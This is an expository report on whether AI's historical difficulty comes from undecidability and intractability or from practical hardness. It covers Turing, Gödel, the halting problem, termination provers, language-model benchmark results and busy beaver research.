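# Why AI Has Been Hard: Undecidability or the Difficulty of Real-World Competence

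## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as reasoning, planning, learning, using language and making sense of what they see. The field took its name from a 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College, and many attendees expected machines as intelligent as humans within a generation. Fifty years later, no such machine existed. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, but none could hold an ordinary conversation.

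Researchers and critics have explained the slow progress of AI in two ways. The first explanation is that in the 1930s logicians proved that some problems have no general method of solution, and since the 1960s computer scientists have identified many more for which every known method is too slow on large cases. If thinking requires solving such problems, the obstacle was mathematical and more effort would not have helped. The second explanation is that seeing, moving about, understanding everyday situations and finishing long jobs without a serious mistake are difficult to engineer, and that for decades nobody had the methods, data or computing power. Which explanation is right affects what to expect next, because a theorem holds for every future computer, whereas researchers could find a missing method as early as next year.

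### What the terms mean

An algorithm is a fixed list of steps, each definite enough for a person to carry out without using judgement. Long division is an algorithm. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing described the idea through a human clerk who works from a book of rules, has as much paper as he needs, and may not depart from the rules in any detail.

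Turing had already defined a mathematical version of this clerk in 1936, now called a Turing machine. It consists of an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of state and symbol, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. A machine with two states can print 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. In state one it writes 0, moves right and switches to state two; in state two it writes 1, moves right and switches back. With a longer table, a machine can do addition, or anything else a modern computer does.

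The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the machines have an endless tape and no time limit so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because memory or time ran out. So if no Turing machine can do a calculation, no computer that anyone could build can do it either. This inference depends on the Church–Turing thesis, accepted by most computer scientists, which holds that any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules can also be done by some Turing machine.

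A problem is undecidable if it asks a yes-or-no question and no single algorithm gives the right answer on every input. For example, Turing's 1936 work implies that no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Undecidability rules out only a checker that is always right, so one that is right about most of the programs people write remains possible. A number or function is uncomputable if no algorithm can calculate it exactly for every input.

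An intractable problem can be solved by an algorithm, but the running time grows so fast with the size of the input that large cases take too long to solve in the worst case, meaning on the hardest inputs of a given size. For example, a delivery driver who wants the shortest round through twenty addresses has about 2.4 billion billion possible orders to choose from. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years. With twenty-five addresses it would need roughly 490 million years. Cleverer methods handle most real delivery rounds well, but on the worst inputs the running time of every known exact method still multiplies as addresses are added. The conjecture that no method can avoid this growth, written P ≠ NP, is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity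 Theory*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that the relative difficulty of a computable function is as much an intrinsic property of it as uncomputability is of other functions.

Practical hardness is difficulty in tasks that the theory of computation does not rule out. For decades, robots could not clear the table in a stranger's kitchen, though a ten-year-old can. The robot has to recognise a half-full glass, guess which leftovers the owner wants to keep, and grip a wet plate. The obstacles are data, methods, computing power, hardware and reliability. In this report, "real-world competence" means doing useful tasks dependably in surroundings that nobody has simplified for the machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is broader and means the ability to do the range of tasks that people can do, although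 definitions differ and some arguments depend on which one is used.

Calling a problem undecidable takes different evidence from calling it hard in practice. Only a proof can show that a problem is undecidable, but someone can refute a claim that it is hard in practice by building a machine that solves it.

### Both explanations in Turing's paper of 1950

Turing's 1950 paper already contains both explanations. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then worked through nine objections to the idea that a machine could do well at this game.

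Turing called one of these objections the mathematical objection. His own theorem shows that a digital computer with unlimited storage, set to answer yes-or-no questions, will answer some wrongly or not at all, however long the interrogator waits. These questions describe a machine and ask whether it will ever answer "Yes" to anything. When the machine described stands in a certain fairly simple relation to the one being questioned, the reply is bound to be wrong or missing. Critics concluded that machines have a disability that the human intellect does not.

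Turing replied that the theorem establishes a limit for any particular machine, but that the critics had only asserted that people have no such limit. He granted that catching a machine in an error we can be sure of gives us a real feeling of superiority, but he argued that people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pride in a machine's mistake. A person who outwits one machine has also outwitted only that machine, and another may answer the same question correctly.

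Turing's reply shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that human minds are subject to the theorem. It does establish that the theorem alone cannot separate people from machines. That requires a second premise about human ability, and the dispute is over that premise. Later writers, above all J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, tried to supply it.

Having set the theorem aside, Turing concluded that "the problem is mainly one of programming". Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the lower end, and thought that most of the capacity was used for visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 binary digits, at least against a blind man. That is about 125 megabytes, some six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was then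 using. He did not expect speed to be an obstacle, since the parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

There remained the labour of filling the store. Turing reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and that some sixty workers, working steadily for fifty years, might therefore finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The sum is easy to check:

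60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits = 1,095,000,000 digits

The total is 1.1 billion digits, close to the storage figure, if the sixty programmers never take a day off. At 250 working days a year, they would produce 750 million. If Turing was counting decimal digits, each worth about 3.3 binary digits, the total rises to about 3.6 billion binary digits. All three totals are within a factor of four of the storage figure. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the programmers would know what to write.

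Turing did not recommend the plan, remarking that a faster method seemed desirable. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would contain little mechanism and many blank sheets, and then educating it. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Researchers eventually got most of their results this way, by training systems on examples instead of writing out rules.

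Two other passages bear on the practical explanation. Turing agreed with critics that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light showing red and green together, but denied that this proves people are not machines. He also kept the body out of the problem by using typed messages, and he thought a machine without legs or eyes could still learn, as Helen Keller had. His estimate of a billion digits therefore covers conversation but leaves out most of seeing and all of moving. He said he did not know whether research should start with an abstract activity such as chess or with teaching English to a machine that had the best sense organs money could buy, and that both were worth trying.

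### McCarthy and Sloman on the theory of computation

John McCarthy, who took part at Dartmouth and spent half a century in the field, addressed the question directly in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of answers for laymen. On whether computability theory and complexity theory are the keys to AI, he wrote that they are "relevant but don't address the fundamental problems of AI".

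McCarthy gave the same reason for both theories. No algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard formal language of mathematics), whether it is a theorem. Nor can any algorithm determine, for every polynomial equation in several variables, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. People regularly solve problems of both sorts but cannot guarantee to solve every one either, so their successes do not support some critics' inference that people can do what computers cannot. People also often solve particular cases of intractable problems much faster than the general algorithms guarantee, but they cannot do so in general. According to McCarthy, AI needs algorithms as capable as people, not perfect ones. He added that success, by humans or programs, seems to depend on properties of problems and methods that neither complexity theorists nor AI researchers had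 managed to identify precisely.

His own explanation was that whenever people do better than computers at a task, the program's designers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires. He said AI was farthest from human level in common sense, after half a century of work on it. He also thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if anyone had known how to program them. That last opinion now looks wrong, because new ideas arrived together with enormous increases in computation. His point about the theorems does not depend on it, since the comparison with human performance holds at any machine speed.

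In *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence* (2002), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued that computers came out of two long engineering traditions, one of machines that automate physical processes and one of machines that operate on abstract things such as numbers. He argued that most of what matters to AI in this history has nothing to do with Turing machines. He had noticed that people who discuss AI without doing it tend to assume that the field is built on Turing machines. In the slides of a talk, *The Irrelevance of Turing machines to AI* (2003), he reported that several of the most popular AI textbooks hardly mentioned them.

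Sloman's main argument has two parts. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine, and there is no reason to think that humans or other animals have such generality, so a theory built around it misses what needs explaining. Turing machines also do one thing at a time in isolation, whereas an animal runs many processes at once that interact with one another and with its surroundings. Sloman concluded that AI needs a good account of architecture, meaning which processes there should be and how they should fit together.

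Sloman also argued that the limit theorems do not apply to a machine that its environment can change, if the environment is not itself equivalent to a Turing machine. His example of something free of such restrictions was a simple device that emits random 0s and 1s. This is the weaker part of his case. No list can contain every sequence the device might emit, but random digits do not supply correct answers to an undecidable question. Contact with an environment would help only if the environment already contained the answers.

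Jerry DeJohn and Eric Dietrich accepted much of this in *Subvert the Dominant Paradigm!*, a review of the book in which Sloman's chapter appeared. They agreed that everyday work in AI does not need Turing machines. But they replied that one may still ask what kind of machine acquires, stores, transforms and uses information, and that the answer is a Turing machine. The theory describes in general terms what the field is doing, even if it does not guide daily work. They also named two discoveries that would refute the view of thinking as computation: a mind that calculated something no Turing machine can, or one that routinely and quickly solved arbitrarily large route-planning problems like the delivery driver's. Nobody has found either. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and neither thinks the theorems are the reason AI was slow.

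### What "slow progress" meant

Progress in AI looked slow compared with the early forecasts. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions, but no machine had met that forecast by then. The Dartmouth group had some grounds for confidence, since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought Logic Theorist, a program that proved elementary theorems in logic, to the conference.

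Two setbacks came in between. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, in a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, found that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised, and the British government ended support for AI research at most universities. Funding recovered in the 1980s around expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, and fell again late in the decade when many of these systems disappointed their buyers. McCarthy's account of MYCIN, an early example from 1974, shows that such programs lacked common sense. MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood, and did better than medical students or practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits. But it represented only bacteria, symptoms and treatments, not patients, hospitals, death or the passage of time, so its users had to supply that knowledge themselves.

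Progress sped up after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, used two graphics cards to train AlexNet. This neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights) recognised images far better than earlier systems. McCarthy had called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness" in 2007, but in 2016 AlphaGo, a system from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five. After that match, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* still maintained that the most articulate computers could not debate a sharp toddler, and that AlphaGo could not read the rules of Go in plain English and write a program to play it. Present language models can write such a program from the rules when asked.

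As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They remain less dependable at physical work in ordinary surroundings, in situations unlike their training, and on long unsupervised jobs. An explanation of why AI has been hard therefore has to account for the decades of delay, these remaining gaps, and how quickly AI overcame so many of the old obstacles.

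## What the halting theorem forbids and what it allows

Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it will finish. People usually mean this result when they say that some tasks are beyond any computer. A program that runs forever when it should stop can freeze a phone or take down a server, so a perfect checker would be valuable. The usual modern version of the proof takes a few lines and goes as follows.

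### The proof

Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. It takes the text of any program and an input for that program, and it always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". The text of a program is a string of characters, so it can also serve as input. For instance, a spelling checker can check the file that contains its own code.

Now write another program, called Contrary, that contains the checker as a component. Contrary takes the text of any program p, asks the checker whether p halts on its own text, and then does the opposite:

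- If the checker replies "halts", Contrary loops forever.
- If the checker replies "runs forever", Contrary stops.

Finally, suppose we run Contrary on its own text. If the checker outputs "halts", Contrary loops forever. If the checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. A perfect checker must give one of these two answers, and both are wrong. Contrary would be easy to write if a perfect checker existed, so no perfect checker can exist.

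Adding a special rule for Contrary does not fix the checker, because the amended checker is a new program with a Contrary of its own. A real checker may get stuck on the question and never reply. Contrary then waits forever, and anybody who knows that the checker got stuck can correctly report that Contrary never halts. So every checker fails on some program, but another checker may get that program right. Turing made a similar point in 1950 when he said that an interrogator who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines.

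Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts. But if a program has not stopped yet, waiting longer never shows that it will run forever. *CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) adds that running a program on one input after another cannot feasibly show that it halts on all of them. Showing that a program runs forever, or that it halts on every input, requires an argument about its code.

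In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) states Rice's theorem as the claim that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and semantic if it depends on which outputs a program produces from which inputs rather than on how the program is written. For example, "always outputs 0" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than a hundred lines" is a property of the program's text that a checker can decide by counting.

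An example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program always outputs 0. Take any program P and any data x, and write a wrapper that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then outputs 0. The wrapper always outputs 0 if P halts on x, and never outputs anything if P does not. Running the checker on the wrapper would therefore determine whether P halts on x, which no algorithm can do in general. Sultan and colleagues list other undecidable questions that software engineers care about, including whether two programs are equivalent and whether a program ever misuses memory.

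### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a halting test that always gives an answer, is always right, and covers every program with every input. The proof no longer applies if any of these requirements is relaxed.

Only an infinite set of questions can be undecidable, and whether a particular program halts on a particular input is a single question. Either a program that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" answers it correctly, though people may not know which. Since a correct algorithm exists for each individual case, no individual case is undecidable in the theorem's sense.

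Halting can be easy to decide for restricted classes of programs. If every loop in a program fixes its number of repetitions before it starts, as in "do this ten times", the program must finish, and a checker only has to confirm that the code has this form. Linux uses a related method for small add-on programs called eBPF programs. It loads one only if its checker can establish that the program finishes, so it rejects some harmless programs.

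A checker can also always be right if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Answering "don't know" for every program would be useless, so the aim is to keep that answer rare. If some wrong answers are acceptable, a checker can give a definite answer for every program, for instance by running each one for a minute and reporting "runs forever" for any that hasn't stopped.

The theorem also depends on the Turing machine's endless tape. The LessWrong essay *Coping with Undecidability* points out that the halting problem is decidable for a machine with finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so if it runs without outside input for more than 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Every real computer is finite, so strictly speaking the theorem applies to none of them. But in practice, checking whether a program halts this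 way would take far too long, even though the problem is decidable, because just one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

### A three-answer checker at work

A small checker can apply two tests to a loop and return "don't know" if both fail. To show that the loop halts, it looks for a whole number that falls on every pass and cannot go below zero while the loop continues, because such a number can fall only finitely many times. To show that the loop runs forever, it looks for a set of values that the program can reach, that the loop cannot leave, and in which the loop never stops.

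Here is a countdown loop, where n starts as any whole number:

    while n > 0:  n = n − 1

Consider a loop that subtracts 1 from n while n > 0. Starting from 5, the values are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Because n falls on every pass and the loop ends when n is no longer above zero, the checker returns "halts". This reasoning covers every starting value, which no number of trial runs could do. If the condition were "while n ≠ 0" and the loop started at −1, the values would be −1, −2, −3 and so on. They would never reach 0, so the checker would return "runs forever".

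A Collatz loop is barely longer:

    while n > 1:  if n is even, n = n / 2;  otherwise n = 3n + 1

Starting from 7, the loop goes through 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and stops at 1 after sixteen passes. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 passes. Because n does not fall on every pass, it can't be used to prove that the loop halts, and the checker finds no other quantity that can. (The number of passes remaining would fall on every pass, but nobody can show that it is finite for every n.) The checker also finds no set of values in which the loop is trapped, so it outputs "don't know".

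Mathematicians are in the same position. The Collatz conjecture holds that the loop halts from every starting number, and *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) still called it a notoriously difficult open problem in October 2026. John Conway proved in 1972 that, for a class of similar rules, no algorithm can decide whether the sequence from a given starting number ever reaches 1. His result is about the class as a whole, so someone may yet prove or refute the original conjecture.

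### Termination provers

Researchers have built practical versions of this checker, called termination provers, and compare them each year in the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the fifteenth contest. Each task in its termination category is to determine whether a C program halts on every possible input, using at most 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory.

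The scoring makes errors expensive. A prover earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program always halts and loses 32 if the program can in fact run forever. It earns 1 point for correctly reporting that a program can run forever, provided that a separate tool confirms its evidence, and loses 16 for a false alarm. Replying "unknown" costs nothing. So if a prover has probability p of being right that a program halts, replying pays on average only when

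2p − 32(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 32/34, or about 94%

The threshold for "runs forever" is 16/17, which is the same number. Below 94% confidence, a prover does better to stay silent.

The three medalists worked on the same 2,146 tasks. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Prover | Solved | Right, but evidence unconfirmed | Wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
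| PROTON | 1,780 | 162 | 1 | 203 |
| UAutomizer | 1,558 | 5 | 0 | 583 |
| AProVE | 1,011 | 42 | 0 | 1,093 |

Together the three gave 4,559 answers and made one mistake, a false alarm by PROTON. They differed mainly in how often they gave no answer. Sultan and colleagues describe how the leaders work. PROTON searches for a recurring loop state, which would prove that the program can run forever. If it finds none, it uses checks that give high confidence that the program terminates. UAutomizer represents a program as a map of its possible paths and uses a logic solver to rule out paths that no real run could follow.

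These results show that provers handle many programs, but they make the provers look closer to settling termination in general than they are. Each task has a known right answer, which excludes programs whose behaviour nobody understands. The 2026 rules also required confirmed evidence only for "runs forever". A reply of "halts" counted if it matched the known answer, so some of PROTON's successes may be well-founded guesses. Scores also vary greatly with the kind of program. On a separate set of 215 termination tasks from Linux device drivers, UAutomizer scored 201 of a possible 257 points and PROTON only 37 (SV-COMP 2026). An older tool, Graves-CPA, finished the main termination category with −994 points because it answered too freely.

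### Language models on the same problems

Sultan and colleagues tested five language models, none of which was designed to prove termination, on all 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 contest. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Meta's CWM and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. About two-thirds of the programs halt on every input. Each model read the code and answered whether the program always halts. If it answered no, it also had to supply a graph of an endless path through the program, which UAutomizer checked. All five models received the same prompt, which the researchers did not tune for the task.

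The researchers collected 20 replies per task and scored them in two ways. The first method used one reply picked at random. The second drew ten replies and entered their answer if all ten agreed, and "unknown" otherwise. The scores below use the second method, and the last column gives the share of correct "runs forever" replies that came with a valid graph.

| Model | Score | "Unknown" after the vote | Valid graphs |
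|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third in the 2025 contest, behind PROTON. Requiring ten replies to agree mattered most for the weaker models. On single replies, Qwen3-32B scored only 225 and GPT-4o scored −5,145, because wrong answers were penalized so heavily. The agreement rule allowed a "don't know" instead of a guess, and Qwen3-32B's score rose more than tenfold.

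The models were much better at giving the right answer than at proving it. GPT-5 classified nearly all the programs correctly, but fewer than half of its correct "runs forever" replies came with a valid graph. The graph format was part of the problem. On 40 short programs, the researchers asked instead for a logical condition describing the inputs that make the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude got the condition exactly right on 87% of attempts, compared with 80% using graphs. On 40 further programs whose conditions involved products and squares, its rate fell to 77%.

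Scores also fell as programs grew longer, and GPT-5's errors clustered in programs that run several threads at once. Memorised answers probably do not explain the results, since renaming the functions and variables made no difference. The comparison with the provers is loose, because the models ran on different hardware with no matching time limit. But the researchers checked the graphs with only one tool, while the contest uses several, and this may have lowered the models' scores. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

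Sultan and colleagues note that language models have done worse than classical solvers on some decidable problems, such as logic puzzles and formal planning, although termination is harder in theory. They suggest that language models may do better on undecidable problems because heuristics suit these problems better than exhaustive search. They also suggest that the test programs for decidable problems are mostly synthetic, while the SV-COMP tasks are closer to code that people write. The second explanation seems stronger, because undecidability depends on a problem's hardest cases, and a benchmark of ordinary programs may contain none of them.

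### The busy beaver problem

The busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, can show more exactly where the difficulty begins. Of the Turing machines with n states and two symbols, some halt when started on a blank tape and others run forever. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell whether a given n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) + 1 steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. An algorithm that calculated BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. BB(n) also grows faster than any sequence an algorithm can calculate. For a fixed n, however, there are finitely many machines, and researchers can try to settle them all. The table gives the number of machines, calculated with the formula in Dos Santos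 and colleagues, and the longest run.

| States | Machines | Longest run that halts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,736 | 6 |
| 3 | about 17 million | 21 |
| 4 | about 26 billion | 107 |
| 5 | about 63 trillion | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about 232,000 trillion | unknown |

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that no five-state machine runs longer before halting took until 2024, because every machine still running after that many steps needed a proof that it never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) presents the proof, which the collaboration's volunteers completed without AI. In July 2026 they finished translating it into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The AI model Claude did most of the translation, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR*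 (2026).

With six states, the longest run is far too long for any computer to simulate. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the best machine known in 1964 ran for 436 steps, and the best in 1990 for about 8.7 million billion. The current record, from June 2025, is more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps. The notation 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, a tower of three tens. In the record, a tower of about eight tens gives the height of a second tower, which gives the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reported that writing this number out in standard notation is physically impossible. Even if somebody announced the exact value of BB(6), nobody could run machines for that many steps to test whether they halt.

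On 30 October 2026 the main list of undecided six-state machines had 608 entries, counting equivalent machines as one, or 1,303 counting them separately. A less formal count gives 998. Volunteers have simulated all the undecided machines for at least ten trillion steps. The number of undecided machines is falling, and BusyBeaverWiki credits AI solvers with much of a jump in solved machines in September 2026. But more simulation will not settle some of the machines that remain.

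The best known of these is Antihydra, which volunteers identified in June 2024. Its tape settles into a regular form, with a block of a ones, a single zero, and then a block of b ones. From there the machine's many small steps add up to three rules:

- If b is even, add 2 to a, and replace b with 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is at least 1, subtract 1 from a, and replace b with 3(b − 1)/2 + 3.
- If b is odd and a is 0, halt.

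Antihydra reaches a = 0, b = 4 after 11 steps. The pairs that follow are (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56), (9, 86), (11, 131) and (10, 198). Like the Collatz loop, the machine treats even and odd values of b differently, and b grows by roughly half each time. The number a goes up by 2 for every even b and down by 1 for every odd b. Antihydra halts only if the odd values of b at some point outnumber the even values by more than two to one.

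That looks extremely unlikely. If b were even or odd at random, like a fair coin, a would rise by half a unit per round on average. Let x be the chance that a ever falls one below its present level. Half the time it does so at once, and half the time it rises by 2 and then has to fall three levels, so

x = 1/2 + x³/2

The solution below 1 is x ≈ 0.618. The chance of ever halting from a level of 1,000 is therefore about 0.618^1,001, or roughly 10^−209. The bbchallenge Collaboration used a random-walk model of this kind to estimate that Antihydra's chance of halting is below 10^−200,000,000.

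But b is not random. The rules fix every value, and nobody has proved that odd values do not eventually dominate. Settling BB(6) requires a proof for every machine, so one unsolved machine like Antihydra is enough to leave BB(6) unsettled, however small its estimated chance of halting. The researchers call such machines Cryptids. By probabilistic estimates, every Cryptid on the BusyBeaverWiki's list except one either almost certainly halts or almost certainly does not, and the exception has a two-in-five chance of halting. Dos Santos and colleagues say it is speculative whether any six-state Cryptid is beyond proof in standard mathematics.

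A Google DeepMind system built on the Gemini model simulated undecided machines, guessed compact rules from the patterns, tested the guesses, and proved them in Lean. For eleven machines with no earlier documented analysis, it proved that the machine behaves exactly like a Collatz-type system. This reduced the question of whether each machine halts to a question in arithmetic, but did not answer it. In a related contest that uses a different kind of program, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved that hundreds of undecided programs never halt. Undecidability did not prevent AI from settling those programs, just as it did not prevent people from settling the five-state machines.

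### People face the same theorem

The halting theorem also limits human checkers because, by the Church–Turing thesis, no method that a person can write down and follow can determine, for every program, whether it halts. People's record on particular cases fits this limit. After finding the longest-running five-state Turing machine that halts, they took 35 years to settle the remaining five-state machines. They have not proved the Collatz conjecture or determined whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts.

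Researchers can also build machines for which accepted axioms cannot settle whether the machine halts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom *Coping with Undecidability* quotes, describes a machine that lists every proof in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but no one can prove that it never halts using those axioms alone. Some of these machines are surprisingly small. In February 2026 BusyBeaverWiki reported one with 372 states that never halts, although the usual axioms of arithmetic are not enough to prove this. In November theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed news of a 192-state machine, which a contributor found with GPT-6 Astra, that halts only if an alternative set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent.

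A person can still be confident that Aaronson's machine runs forever, because mathematicians have used the axioms for a century without finding a contradiction, but a machine could use the same evidence. Whether Gödel's related theorem shows that human insight goes further than a machine can is a separate dispute. Programmers manage without a general method because most of the loops they write resemble the countdown, and they test or rewrite the rest.

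## Arguments that undecidability limits AI

So far as anyone can tell, the halting theorem limits people and machines equally, but several writers have argued from it, or from a related theorem that Kurt Gödel proved five years earlier, that AI must fall short. Some of these arguments, if sound, would rule out building a human-level machine. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose held that human insight goes beyond every computer, and some definitions of AGI require it to solve problems that no algorithm can solve. The other arguments concern only what anyone can guarantee about a machine, for example that it never errs, never does harm or never invents a fact. People lack these guarantees too, so a system can lack them all and still do most of what people do.

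### Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds exceed machines

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, specified exactly enough that a machine can check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that covers the ordinary arithmetic of whole numbers is incomplete, meaning that there is a statement of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor refute.

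Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. With this code he constructed, for a given system F, a sentence G that amounts to "F contains no proof of G". Suppose F did prove G. A machine could check that proof by arithmetic, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists, and this is the negation of G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true, because G amounts to exactly that. (Showing that F cannot refute G either takes a slightly stronger assumption, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936 by using a different sentence.)

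The same reasoning yields Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. F is strong enough to carry out the argument above, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, turned the first theorem against the idea that minds are machines in 1961. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs roughly as follows:

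1. If a person's mathematical reasoning is the working of a machine, then some formal system F proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that the person can establish.
2. The person's reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G.
4. The person can see that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true.
5. So the person can establish a statement that F cannot prove, which contradicts premise 1. The person is not a machine.

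Premise 3 follows from Gödel's theorem, and nobody disputes it. Critics usually reject premise 4, that the person can see that F is consistent. The theorem shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To do better than F, the person has to establish that F is consistent. But F by assumption captures everything the person can establish, so premise 4 requires people to establish that their own reasoning is consistent, and nobody knows how to do that. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

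In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." The sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody concludes from this that everyone else has a more powerful mind than Lucas.

Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. He considered only the mathematical beliefs that mathematicians regard as unassailable, and concluded that mathematicians do not reach them by an algorithm they could know to be sound. They might still use an algorithm whose soundness they cannot know, but Penrose found this implausible. He then added a version in which a mathematician who is confident in her own soundness comes to believe "I am F" and derives a contradiction. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that claiming to know one's own soundness produces a contradiction by itself, whether or not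 one is a machine.

In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and several colleagues offered a different argument, which does not require people to know that they are consistent. No algorithm can calculate the busy beaver number for every number of states, but people have found the first five. If people who have found the number for n states can always eventually find the number for n + 1, then people can do something that no machine can. Bringsjord and his colleagues presented the argument as formidable but not conclusive. Its weak point is the assumption that people can always find the next number. The record so far, which machines have helped to extend, fits equally well with people getting stuck at six.

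The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI rather than from logic. Their *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019) ranks machines by what they can learn, from plain automation through rule-based systems and neural networks to creative machines and, at the top, machines that think and understand. They found no working machine on the top two levels and ended with the "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable. They gave some good reasons to expect difficulty. Builders of expert systems found that experts know things they cannot put into rules. Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, grew to millions of entries but never made an expert system behave like a human. Much of what people know also lies in their dealings with other people.

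These reasons explain why writing down rules failed. They do not show that no algorithm exists, because a network can learn an ability from examples even when nobody can state the rules. Denning and Lewis called tasks "not computable" when nobody yet knew how to program them. They also placed no machines at their creative level, which is hard to defend now that machines have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

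All these arguments depend on the human mind having something that no computer can imitate. Penrose accepted this and looked for it in physics. He proposed that a future theory joining quantum mechanics and gravity will be non-computable, and that the brain uses the processes it describes. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has replied in interviews that nobody has yet found anything non-computable in nature. That does not rule out such a process, but Penrose's proposal requires that one exist and that it operate inside warm, wet brain cells, and there is no accepted evidence of either.

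### AGI as the ability to solve every problem

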